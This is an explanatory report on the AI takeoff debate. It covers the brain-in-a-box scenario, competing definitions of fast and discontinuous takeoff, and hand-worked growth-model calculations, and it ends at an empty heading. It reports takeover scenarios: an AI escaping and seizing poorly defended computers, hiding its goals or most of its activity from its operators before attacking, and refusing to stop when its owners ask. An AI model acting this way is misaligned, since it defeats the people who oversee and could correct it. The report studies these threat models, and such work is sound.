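# Discontinuous and continuous AI takeoff, and what a brain-in-a-box takeover requires

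## The brain-in-a-box scenario and its two assumptions

The brain-in-a-box scenario describes how artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world. A small team builds a single, unimpressive AI system, which becomes far more capable than any human within days, weeks or months and then takes over. During that time, the world is still much like today's, with no comparable AI elsewhere and nobody prepared for one.

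Researchers who worry about catastrophe from AI have argued over this scenario since 2008. It was once a common picture of the danger but has lost most of its following. Steven Byrnes still defends much of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he complains that the great majority of his colleagues in AI safety consider it somewhere between extremely unlikely and already refuted.

The brain-in-a-box scenario combines the assumptions that AI progress is discontinuous and that it is fast. People have tended to accept or reject both together, although someone could reasonably believe one and doubt the other.

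### How the story goes

The best-known early versions come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his chief critic, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

The brain-in-a-box scenario starts with a handful of programmers. Yudkowsky pictured a team much like the hopeful AI projects of the time, which finds a few deep insights, combines them with published work, and develops the result in private. At a 2011 debate, an audience member asked him whether such a team would release nothing until it had the system that was going to take over the world, and he said yes.

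For some time the system is unimpressive. Then it becomes good enough at programming to improve its own code. The improved version is better at making improvements, so it makes more of them, and its abilities grow until they approach the limits of its hardware.

Next the AI gets out, either by escaping or because its owners release it. Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility of an AI that seizes all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against any rival AI. Hanson had opened the argument in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff build tools that help them build better tools. UberTool keeps the best of these to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that such a company had even a tiny chance of doing this, and why they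 should believe it of an AI if they wouldn't believe it of a company.

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI then invents molecular nanotechnology, which for him includes microscopic factories that copy themselves. This lets it act on the physical world very quickly, and by then nobody can stop it. What happens to people depends on the AI's goals. In the typical telling, as Byrnes summarises it, humans die because the AI does not care at all whether they live.

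Estimates of how long the climb takes differ. In December 2008, Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson measured capability as total capacity to get things done, something like economic output, and guessed that it would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which is one doubling about every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it reached nanotechnology, and more growth afterwards. A day after Hanson's post, he wrote that the core of his argument didn't require the climb to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years.

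### Where the name comes from

Yudkowsky used the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" in June 2011, when he debated Hanson in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to the transcript in their book, he told the audience that this was the scenario he and his colleagues tended to picture, and that he had liked the phrase so much he stole it from someone else, whom he did not name.

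Hanson took the phrase to mean that something very small becomes very big, very quickly, and outcompetes the entire rest of the world as it grows. To him this sounded like a James Bond villain on a private island, or Captain Nemo inventing all of submarine technology with a couple of helpers. He thought it was possible but unlikely, much less likely than Yudkowsky believed, and worth somebody's time to guard against.

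The motion in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, records that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards. He adds that this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

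The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* took this argument from the readers of a few blogs to a much wider public. Bostrom also considered slower routes and outcomes with several powerful AIs, but most readers remember the scenario in which a single system rapidly becomes far more capable and seizes control. He added a stage of covert preparation to the takeover, in which the AI hides its goals until it is strong enough to act openly.

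### The words the debate runs on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human can. Byrnes's test is whether the AI can write a business plan, found the company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without any human intervention. Some humans can do that, so an AI that falls well short of it lacks some ability that those humans have.

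A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. People don't fear pocket calculators for beating everyone at arithmetic, but a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in physics, law, salesmanship and military planning too.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability (AGI) to far beyond it (superintelligence). Authors use different start and end points, which makes their estimates of its length hard to compare. Yudkowsky measured from when an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, which he thought would probably come well before it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. Byrnes measures from when a new kind of AI first does anything that looks impressive.

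Recursive self-improvement is when an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does that research better. For example, an AI might find a way to train its successor in half the time, and the smarter successor might find the next saving sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good had this idea long before the current debate and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In Yudkowsky's 2011 retelling, an AI smarter than its makers would also be better than them at designing AI, and so would the AI it designed.

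An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what people want of it. For example, an AI trained to raise a factory's output is misaligned if it keeps doing so after the owners ask it to stop. In Yudkowsky's scenario, misalignment comes about because researchers with a shallow understanding of their own system build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Most of its changes make it more capable, some also shift its goals, and nobody is checking. Eventually it becomes clever enough to rewrite itself without changing its goals further, and it keeps whatever goals it has by then forever.

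A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one actor to overcome all opposition. A company with the best AI in the world and most of the customers falls far short of this, because it still has to obey courts, whose orders the police can enforce. For Byrnes, an AI has a decisive strategic advantage when it could kill everyone and run the world by itself.

### The jump and the speed

The brain-in-a-box scenario makes two assumptions. The first is that AI capability, or its growth rate, jumps suddenly at some point, breaking from the earlier trend. The second is that progress is very fast once AI is good at AI research, so little time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence.

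Suppose two vehicles set out for a town 200 kilometres away. One is an old tractor with a bad clutch, which lurches from a standstill to its top speed of 20 kilometres an hour and arrives ten hours later. The other is a high-speed train, which pulls out gently, keeps gathering speed, and arrives within an hour. The train gets there much sooner, even though only the tractor's speed jumped.

AI progress could jump suddenly and then slow down. Someone might find a method that turns a useless program into a competent scientist overnight, after which every further improvement has to wait for slow experiments or new chip factories. Progress could also be continuous and still become very fast. AI might take over a tenth of the work of AI research, then a third, then nearly all of it, with each improvement bringing the next a little sooner. No single month would look like a break with the past, yet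 going from human level to superintelligence might take less than a year.

The brain-in-a-box story uses both assumptions. The jump in capability explains how the story can begin with an unimpressive system in a world much like today's. If capability rose smoothly, slightly weaker AIs would have come first, people would have put them to work, and governments and rival companies would have been able to examine them. Nobody catches up, or works out what is happening and shuts the AI down, because it goes from dangerous to unstoppable too quickly.

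Yudkowsky and Hanson did not separate the speed of a takeoff from its discontinuity in 2008, but the difference shows in one of their exchanges. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI's rise might take two years, but he still expected its growth to change abruptly once it could improve itself. Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about one project in one place, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

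That answer assumes that other projects won't catch up, which neither a jump nor fast progress guarantees. If progress is slower, the leading project needs secrecy or some other protection, in place of speed, to keep its lead. Even if a jump is followed by very fast progress, other projects may copy the breakthrough while it is happening. Hanson argued in 2011 that if people with machines in different basements each find small improvements and share them, all the machines get better together. The claim that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else (a local takeoff) therefore needs its own argument. So does the claim that the danger goes away once the jump is in doubt, since a very fast and perfectly smooth takeoff might still leave one project far ahead.

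### The debate since 2008

- 2008: Yudkowsky and Hanson argue on the blog *Overcoming Bias* over whether one AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2018: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that weaker AI will already have sped up the economy before any superintelligence arrives. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, examines the arguments for a jump and finds them unconvincing.
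- 2020: Sammy Martin, a writer on AI risk, separates the claim that progress will jump from the claim that it will be fast.
- 2021: Christiano and Yudkowsky debate takeoff speeds directly. Sam Clarke and Martin compare the brain in a box with six other stories of AI takeover.
- 2025: Byrnes defends a sudden, local takeoff that comes from a kind of AI nobody has yet invented and does not need recursive self-improvement.

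## What counts as a jump and what counts as fast

Whether AI progress counts as sudden or fast depends on what you measure. Researchers measure different things, and some use "fast" for what others call "discontinuous". Two people can therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether to call them a fast takeoff.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. Later writers have built on this definition. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if the best chess program gains 50 rating points a year and a new one is rated 500 points higher, the discontinuity is ten years. In 2007, the ratings of actual chess programs jumped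 by a little over five years' worth of progress.

This takes some judgment, because people can extend the same trend in different ways. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the rival terms, points out that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. Anyone who extended the eighteenth-century trend without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have underestimated the next hundred years of progress.

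AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of anything new. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but not an interesting discontinuity. By the same reasoning, the arrival of the first AGI would not be an interesting discontinuity in itself, but it would be one if something people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, jumped at the same time.

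Sammy Martin's definition in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) also covers sudden changes in speed. He calls progress discontinuous when it switches to a new growth mode, which appears as a step either in what AI can do or in how quickly it is improving. For example, an AI might improve by one point a year for decades, then suddenly start improving by a hundred points a year. At first its ability would barely have changed, so there would be no extra years of progress to count, but Martin would say the discontinuity had already happened. A month later, the AI would have gained about eight points, equal to about eight years of progress at the old rate.

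Martin doesn't count growth that keeps speeding up along a single curve as a jump. World output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. If one curve describes the whole period, he calls the growth continuous but fast, even though the industrial revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia. AI Impacts treats recursive self-improvement similarly. Each step would be only a little quicker than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, although the people living through it might not notice the difference.

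### How to measure speed

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from an AI of roughly human level to one vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. He chose these lengths based on what people could do in the meantime. Governments can react and developers can test one slightly stronger system after another if takeoff lasts decades, but they can do very little if it lasts a few hours.

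Bostrom times takeoff from when AI reaches human level, but there may be no particular day when that happens, because AI will probably pass humans at some tasks long before others. The researcher Tobias Baumann suggested measuring how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises, which doesn't require identifying that day.

Christiano also defines takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. (If output never doubles within a year, the survey of definitions suggests calling this "no takeoff".) World output now grows by about 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, the world therefore spends several years between today's growth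 rate and annual doubling, with AI that is already transforming the economy but has not yet reached its full effect.

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading, because even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano's slow takeoff includes a doubling of world output in four years. The fastest doubling in Tom Davidson's table of the past seven thousand years took about fifteen years and ended in 1977.

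His fast takeoff would need an acceleration with hardly any precedent. In work for AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo searched historical estimates for times when output doubled over some period without having already doubled over a period four times as long. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The records for that period are sparse.

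Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. A task counts once AI could readily automate it, even if nobody lets it. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. If bookkeeping accounted for 2 percent of all pay for cognitive tasks, an AI that could only do bookkeeping would score 2 percent. The cognitive parts of manual jobs also count, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe.

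Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also defines "readily". Adapting a workplace to the AI must be profitable, and organisations must be able to do it within a year if they make it a priority. There must also be enough computer chips to run as many copies of the AI as needed to replace the people doing the task. Nobody can yet observe this percentage directly. Davidson calculates it from a model of economic growth and admits that most of his measures of capability are hard to check against real-world evidence.

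### The four combinations

Jumps and speed can combine in four ways. In the table below, "fast" means superintelligence follows human-level AI within a few years, and "slow" means it takes decades.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | AI learns one occupation after another, and superintelligence arrives fifty years after human-level AI. | AI does a growing share of AI research, which speeds up steadily, and superintelligence arrives a year after human-level AI. |
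| **Discontinuous** | A new method produces human-level AI overnight, but going further takes forty years of experiments and better chips. | A new method produces human-level AI overnight, and the AI makes itself superintelligent within weeks, as in the brain-in-a-box scenario. |

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous but fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but nobody would want to ski down. Davidson forecasts this kind of progress. He expects AI to take about three years to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, and to be well beyond human ability within another year.

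*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses similar distinctions to place the main participants in the debate. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion and also a discontinuity that doesn't depend on self-improvement. Christiano expects the explosion without the discontinuity, and Hanson expects neither. Hanson still thinks progress could become fast, with the world economy doubling every few months.

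Other writers' labels often don't match this table. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, sort seven stories into fast and slow, but by "fast" they mean a sudden jump in capability, much bigger than past progress would suggest. In one of their fast stories, several AI systems become superintelligent over several months, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably.

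Suppose AI improves smoothly but ever faster. World output doubles over four years, then AI reaches human level, and eight months later it is superintelligent. Most people who lived through this would probably call it fast, but Bostrom would call it a moderate takeoff. Christiano would call it slow because the four-year doubling came first, and Clarke and Martin would group it with their slow scenarios because there was no jump.

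### The dispute over economic output

Davidson argues for using gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output, because it tends to rise and fall with other things that matter, such as military power and technological progress. Kokotajlo thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. He sees no good reason to assume that the abilities AI needs to bring this about are the same ones it needs to speed up the economy, or that both sets take effect equally quickly.

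An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still be worth the money as the real power behind a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy might mean designing new products, building factories and competing with established companies, which could take years, while wars and political takeovers are sometimes quicker.

Kokotajlo also offered a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was apparently still following its ancient trend. A critic replied that the trend had already changed by then. Britain's population, for instance, grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

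His two hypothetical futures are more persuasive, because they only have to be possible. In the first, impressive AI products alarm people for years but spread so slowly that they hardly affect the growth figures. By the time they do, a far more powerful AI has arrived, and growth leaps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. This takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, although everyone had plenty of warning. In the second, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises anyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

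Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer: small failures to learn from before any catastrophe, AI systems that differ from one another, widespread worry, several projects near the front, and a world that has already changed a great deal. He admits that this definition is vague, but prefers it to a precise definition of the wrong thing. By his account, Christiano still expects growth to come first, because companies will be able to develop and sell AI products much faster than older kinds of product.

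Even if AI improves gradually, its takeoff may still count as "fast" by Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative, so its steady growth would be hard to see in total economic output. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour.

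Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. In the year after AI output reaches 100, it grows to 300, so total output rises from 200 to 400 and the economy doubles in a year for the first time. In the four years before that year began, AI output had grown from about 1 unit to 100, so the total had risen from about 101 to 200. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff just about qualifies as slow.

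If AI output instead grows fivefold each year, just as smoothly, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 33 units, and the total goes from 133 to 267. In the four years before that, AI added only about a third to the economy, so this takeoff counts as fast, although no jump occurred in either case.

Christiano's reply gives reasons why takeoff might fall on either side of the line. People and AI will probably produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which spreads the growth over a longer time. But AI companies may use much of their AI for AI research, and progress could then speed up while AI is still a small part of the economy. He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with almost all of the fast cases close to the line. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some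 measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value placed on AI research.

Yudkowsky objects that the test leaves out what he expects. When he and Christiano argued about it online in September 2021, he said that in his main scenario growth stays at around 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies, so there is never a year of enormous growth to record. He was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system as a doubling of output, and in that case he was sure that no four-year doubling would come before it.

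He expects this partly because laws and institutions, more than technology, hold the economy back. An AI that cuts the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour makes little difference if approval takes months. Powerful AIs could therefore exist for some time without much effect on growth, until one can get around the institutions altogether.

Christiano answered that AI would become useful gradually. At some point it would double the overall speed of AI research, even with all human delays included, and it might double it again six months later and then again after another three. He said his prediction would be wrong if human gatekeepers prevented this. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds. Research would then speed up suddenly without a jump in the AI's abilities.

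Yudkowsky has a point that the growth test would be no use if the world ended while growth was at 5 percent. But this doesn't make his forecast more likely, and he still needs to explain why weaker AI would have so little effect first.

Davidson reports GDP figures but measures takeoff mainly by capability, because the economy may react too little, or only long after AI has become dangerous. In his model, if the world had unlimited AI labour but only its existing machines and technology, GDP would rise about fourfold and then stop, so someone who watched only GDP could miss most of the increase in what AI can do.

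### Smooth on what scale?

A reader of Martin's essay doubted that continuous and discontinuous progress really differ. The reader argued that every event is smooth when seen closely enough, since even a computer chip consists of electrons that move continuously, and that on the scale of evolution, all the progress from pointed sticks to superintelligence is nearly instant. The reader then imagined somebody running code that gained total power within a millisecond, and asked what evidence could show whether this was a jump or just very fast growth.

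A comment on *Continuity Assumptions* argues that AI progress is never literally continuous, because developers build models one at a time. The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, was clearly a separate step. People can therefore only disagree about how big the steps are.

Martin replied that he was describing trends, and that the words are more useful for predicting the future than for classifying the past. He would look at how the AI improves. If systems just below some level find a few improvements and then run out of ideas, while systems just above it keep finding more, then growth has switched to a new mode, even if the underlying physical process was continuous.

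*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* recommends dropping the mathematical word "continuous", because whether progress is continuous doesn't determine how predictable it is. A staircase is discontinuous but easy to predict after a few steps, while an S-shaped curve is continuous but very hard to extrapolate from its lower half to the point where it levels off. The post argues that the useful question is whether future progress will resemble past progress, because this affects whether people will recognise dangerous AI as it approaches and respond in time.

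The time available between steps can matter more than whether the curve is smooth. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to test a model properly. If AI goes smoothly from harmless to dangerous over two years, the laboratory can test several models and learn from its mistakes. If the same change takes three days, it can't properly test any models in that time. Small jumps a year apart would be much safer than that three-day change, even though they are discontinuous.

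Christiano claimed that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost managed it an hour earlier.

Martin thinks that groups of weaker AIs could supervise a stronger one even during a very fast takeoff, as long as each new system was only slightly more capable than its supervisors. A big jump would leave the supervisors too far behind. A comment on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests measuring how much faster AI improves than humans do, since people may be able to learn from AI and use it to keep up.

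More time helps only if the operators can see warning signs. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing. It would do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to get caught, and its operators would think it was well behaved. Once it could hide everything, it would attack. Its skill at hiding might have improved quite smoothly, but the operators would see nothing wrong until the attack.

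## A growth model that separates suddenness from speed

A single equation can produce all four combinations of sudden or gradual change and fast or slow growth. Sammy Martin assembled it in 2020 from two older pieces, one by Yudkowsky and one by Bostrom. One number sets how sudden the change is, and another sets how strongly AI improves itself. You can raise either one while holding the other fixed and see how a rival project fares. The equation is much too simple to forecast anything, but it shows the separate effect of each assumption.

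### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) starts with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, so his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he kept putting the interest into more bonds, his money would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky uses the example to distinguish a single improvement from a loop in which every gain adds to the next.

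His main example is computer chips, whose speed he took to double about every eighteen months. In convenient units of time, this is

speed = e^t

One of Yudkowsky's readers had argued that chip improvement already feeds on itself, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky suggested imagining that Intel's engineers got computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that chips might then double in speed every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because a shortage of computing power isn't what holds the engineers back.

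Now suppose the engineers are software and run on the chips they design. Whenever the chips double in speed, so do the engineers. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second takes nine, the third takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If y is the total time the engineers have experienced, then

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at a definite date, C. If these engineers got chips from six doublings in the future, they would immediately work 64 times as fast. Even a long delay in the research would hardly matter. Yudkowsky imagined an obstacle that takes the engineers ten years of their own time to get past, which after eight doublings would be only two weeks on the calendar.

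Yudkowsky didn't think any of this would happen. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and the example only has faster minds, while he was more interested in smarter ones. He also accepted that a loop can be slower than the process it replaces if each extra year of thought produces less than the last. Hanson complained in the comments that the model was too stark and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He had already pointed out that several kinds of growth can reinforce one another without overall growth speeding up. So a loop doesn't by itself show that progress will keep accelerating, and someone has to estimate how strong the loop is.

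### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more general rule:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the effort.

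In *Superintelligence 6*, her 2014 reading guide to a chapter of the book, Katja Grace explained how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working time on searches. This saves 0.05 percent of their working time, so Google's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The loop would become strong only if Google's products did nearly everything for its staff, from driving them to work to organising their thoughts.

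Bostrom's rule is true by definition, as Grace pointed out, so it can't show that takeoff will be fast. The speed depends on how effort and difficulty change as AI gets smarter. Bostrom expected effort to rise, at first because human-level AI would attract money and later because AI would do the research. Grace thought this argument was weak, since projects often attract more money without coming to rival the rest of the world. She also found that a sharp rise in funding for renewable energy around 1980 had surprisingly little effect on the technology's progress. This was a quick look at one example, but it suggests that effort and progress are less closely connected than the rule makes them seem.

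To get a curve out of the rule, Martin follows Bostrom in assuming that people put a constant effort, c, into improving AI. He also assumes that intelligence, I, has been growing exponentially. Both can only be true if AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, with a recalcitrance of 1/I. While people do all the work,

dI/dt = cI

and once the AI adds its own intelligence to the effort,

dI/dt = I(c + I)

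Growth stays exponential with people alone, but with the AI's help, intelligence goes to infinity at a definite date, much as the speed of Yudkowsky's engineers does.

The assumption of constant effort is doubtful, because spending on AI research has grown very quickly. Exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress even if AI were no easier to improve now than before. In that case, an AI that took over the research would keep improving exponentially, perhaps at a high rate, but it would not reach infinity in a finite time.

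### Martin's two settings

In Bostrom's version, self-improvement switches on all at once, whereas Christiano expects it to build up gradually. Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, allows for both views by adding a fraction, f(I), that rises from 0 to 1 as AI gets smarter:

dI/dt = I(c + s·f(I)·I)

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − T)))

The fraction represents how much of its intelligence an AI can usefully apply to improving itself. It follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve centred on T, the level that Martin identifies with AGI.

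The number d sets how sudden the change is. Suppose T is 3. If d is 1, an AI at level 2 can use 27 percent of its intelligence to improve itself, and an AI at level 4 can use 73 percent. If d is 10, an AI at level 2 can use almost none and an AI at level 4 can use almost all. If d is infinite, the curve becomes a step, as in Bostrom's version.

The number s sets how strong self-improvement is once it is under way. If s is 2, the AI contributes twice the effort expected from its intelligence alone, and if s is 0.5, it contributes half as much as expected.

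Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* gives a reason to expect a tiny s for a single AI. It estimates that about 30,000 people work on understanding and improving intelligence, so one AI with the ability of one of those people would barely affect the pace of progress. Such an AI would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. A developer that ran 30,000 copies could affect the pace much more, so s depends on the number and speed of the copies as well as how clever each one is.

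Martin found that a smoother change brings AGI sooner, because weaker AI has already been speeding up progress. In one set of runs, AI reached the AGI level at time 1.5 with a very gradual change (d = 0.5), but only after time 2 with a step.

### Four takeoffs worked by hand

The numbers below are this report's own calculations, made by solving Martin's equation by hand with c = 1, a starting intelligence of 1 and a threshold of 3. To keep the algebra short, f either steps from 0 to 1 at the threshold or rises in a straight line (f = I/3) until it reaches 1 there. Assuming ordinary research doubles AI's intelligence every year, one unit of time is about 17 months.

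In a sudden and fast takeoff, f is a step and s is 5. Intelligence grows as e^t until it reaches 3, which takes ln 3 = 1.10 units, or 19 months. The growth rate then jumps from 1 to 1 + 5 × 3 = 16. Above the threshold, the time left before intelligence goes to infinity is

ln(1 + 1/(sI))

At the threshold this is ln(16/15), or 0.065 units. The whole climb from AGI to infinity takes 34 days.

A sudden but slow takeoff has the same step, with s reduced to 0.1. AI reaches the threshold on the same day as before, but the growth rate only rises from 1 to 1.3. People still do most of the work until intelligence reaches 10. Intelligence goes to infinity 1.47 units, a little over two years, after AI reaches the threshold.

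If takeoff is smooth and fast, f rises in a straight line and s is 5. The growth rate is 2.7 at the start, 7.7 when intelligence reaches 2, and 16 at the threshold. Intelligence reaches the threshold after 0.20 units, or three and a half months, and goes to infinity 34 days later, the same interval as after the sudden jump.

This smooth example starts late, when AI already does more than half the work of improving itself. If we extend the same line backwards, AI was adding a tenth to the normal rate of progress about 20 months before the threshold and had doubled the normal rate about five months before. Someone who kept good records would have noticed the acceleration. In the sudden version, the same person would see ordinary growth until the day of the jump, and would then have 34 days left.

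### A rival seven weeks behind

The last column adds a rival project that follows the same curve as the leader but is 0.1 units, or about seven and a half weeks, behind. It shows where the rival is when the leader's AI reaches an intelligence of 30, ten times the threshold.

| Takeoff | Time to threshold | Growth rate at threshold | Threshold to infinity | Rival when leader is at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
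| Sudden, fast (s = 5) | 1.10 | jumps from 1 to 16 | 0.065 | 2.9 |
| Sudden, slow (s = 0.1) | 1.10 | jumps from 1 to 1.3 | 1.47 | 21 |
| Smooth, fast (s = 5) | 0.20 | has risen gradually to 16 | 0.065 | 1.9 |
| Smooth, slow (s = 0.1) | 0.98 | has risen gradually to 1.3 | 1.47 | 21 |

In the sudden and fast takeoff, the leader goes from 3 to 30 in a month, while the rival hasn't reached the threshold. The rival is even further behind in the smooth and fast takeoff, because the leader's growth was already speeding up before the threshold. If self-improvement is weak, the rival stays close to the leader whether or not there was a jump. In this model, the gap therefore depends on how fast the takeoff is, and the effect of a jump is to remove the warning.

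The lead has to be long compared with the takeoff. In the sudden and fast case, a rival only five days behind would be at 12 when the leader reached 30, which might be close enough to matter. The model's implications therefore depend heavily on the size of real leads between developers.

Martin came close to this conclusion in the comments under his post. A reader thought the two camps disagreed mainly about whether one project would pull ahead of the world, rather than how long takeoff would last. Martin replied that he called this a "practical discontinuity", where a single project seems to outsiders to explode out of nowhere. He thought a jump in the ability to self-improve would be enough to cause one, but that steep continuous growth could too.

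The figures above support him about steep continuous growth, but they don't support the idea that a jump is enough by itself. A jump produces a practical discontinuity only if self-improvement is strong after it. With a step and an s of 0.1, the rival is still at 21 when the leader reaches 30, so the leader hasn't suddenly pulled far ahead.

### The same model in years of economic growth

Martin also applied Christiano's four-year doubling test to the equation. He used the same numbers as in the fast cases above (c = 1, s = 5, a start at 1 and a threshold at 3) and matched the model's ordinary doubling time to the economy's, which he put at a little over 23 years. He called it irresponsible to assume that this applies to the real economy.

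With a gradual change, he reported doublings of about 9, 4 and 1 years, so the takeoff was slow by Christiano's test. With a sudden change, he reported 23, 23 and 1 years, so it was fast. The second 23 seems to be a mistake. The second doubling takes output from 2 to 4, and the jump comes at 3, so this doubling should be shorter than the first. Solving the equation by hand gives about 23, 14 and 1 years. The takeoff is still fast, because there is no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling.

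But the sudden case fails Christiano's test only because s is high. If s is 0.1, the doublings after the jump take roughly 16, 12, 9, 5 and 3 years, and the first one-year doubling comes later still. Christiano's test would class this takeoff as slow even though it contains a discontinuity.

### Diminishing returns

The model's most important omission is that improvements may get harder to find. Martin has recalcitrance fall forever as intelligence rises. Economists usually leave this open by writing

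dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of technology (or here, of AI), k is a constant and r measures the returns to further progress. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1, slower than that if r is lower, and goes to infinity at a definite date if r is higher. Once self-improvement dominates, Martin's equation is close to the case where r is 2. That is a strong assumption, and the evidence on returns to AI research has to decide whether anything like it is true.

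In a discussion titled *Mathematical Models of Progress*, Martin acknowledged that his equation leaves out the possibility that each gain in intelligence is much harder than the last. He suggested dividing f by I to allow for this. Growth then moves to a new, faster exponential instead of running away.

This helps the rival a great deal. Suppose there is a jump and s is 5, as before. The growth rate leaps from 1 to 6 and stays there, so AI's intelligence doubles every two months instead of every year. When the leader reaches 30, the rival is at about 16. The leader will never be more than 1.8 times as intelligent as the rival. A jump followed by very fast progress is therefore not enough for the leader to hopelessly outclass a rival seven weeks behind. In Martin's original version, the leader pulls far ahead because growth keeps accelerating.

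Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down how much further progress it expects from a given investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could prove it wrong. This would help, but as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), whether growth goes to infinity depends on the returns at every level of ability, including those nobody has reached. High returns today are therefore some evidence of a future explosion, but they can't confirm it.

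### Computing power and the time each round takes

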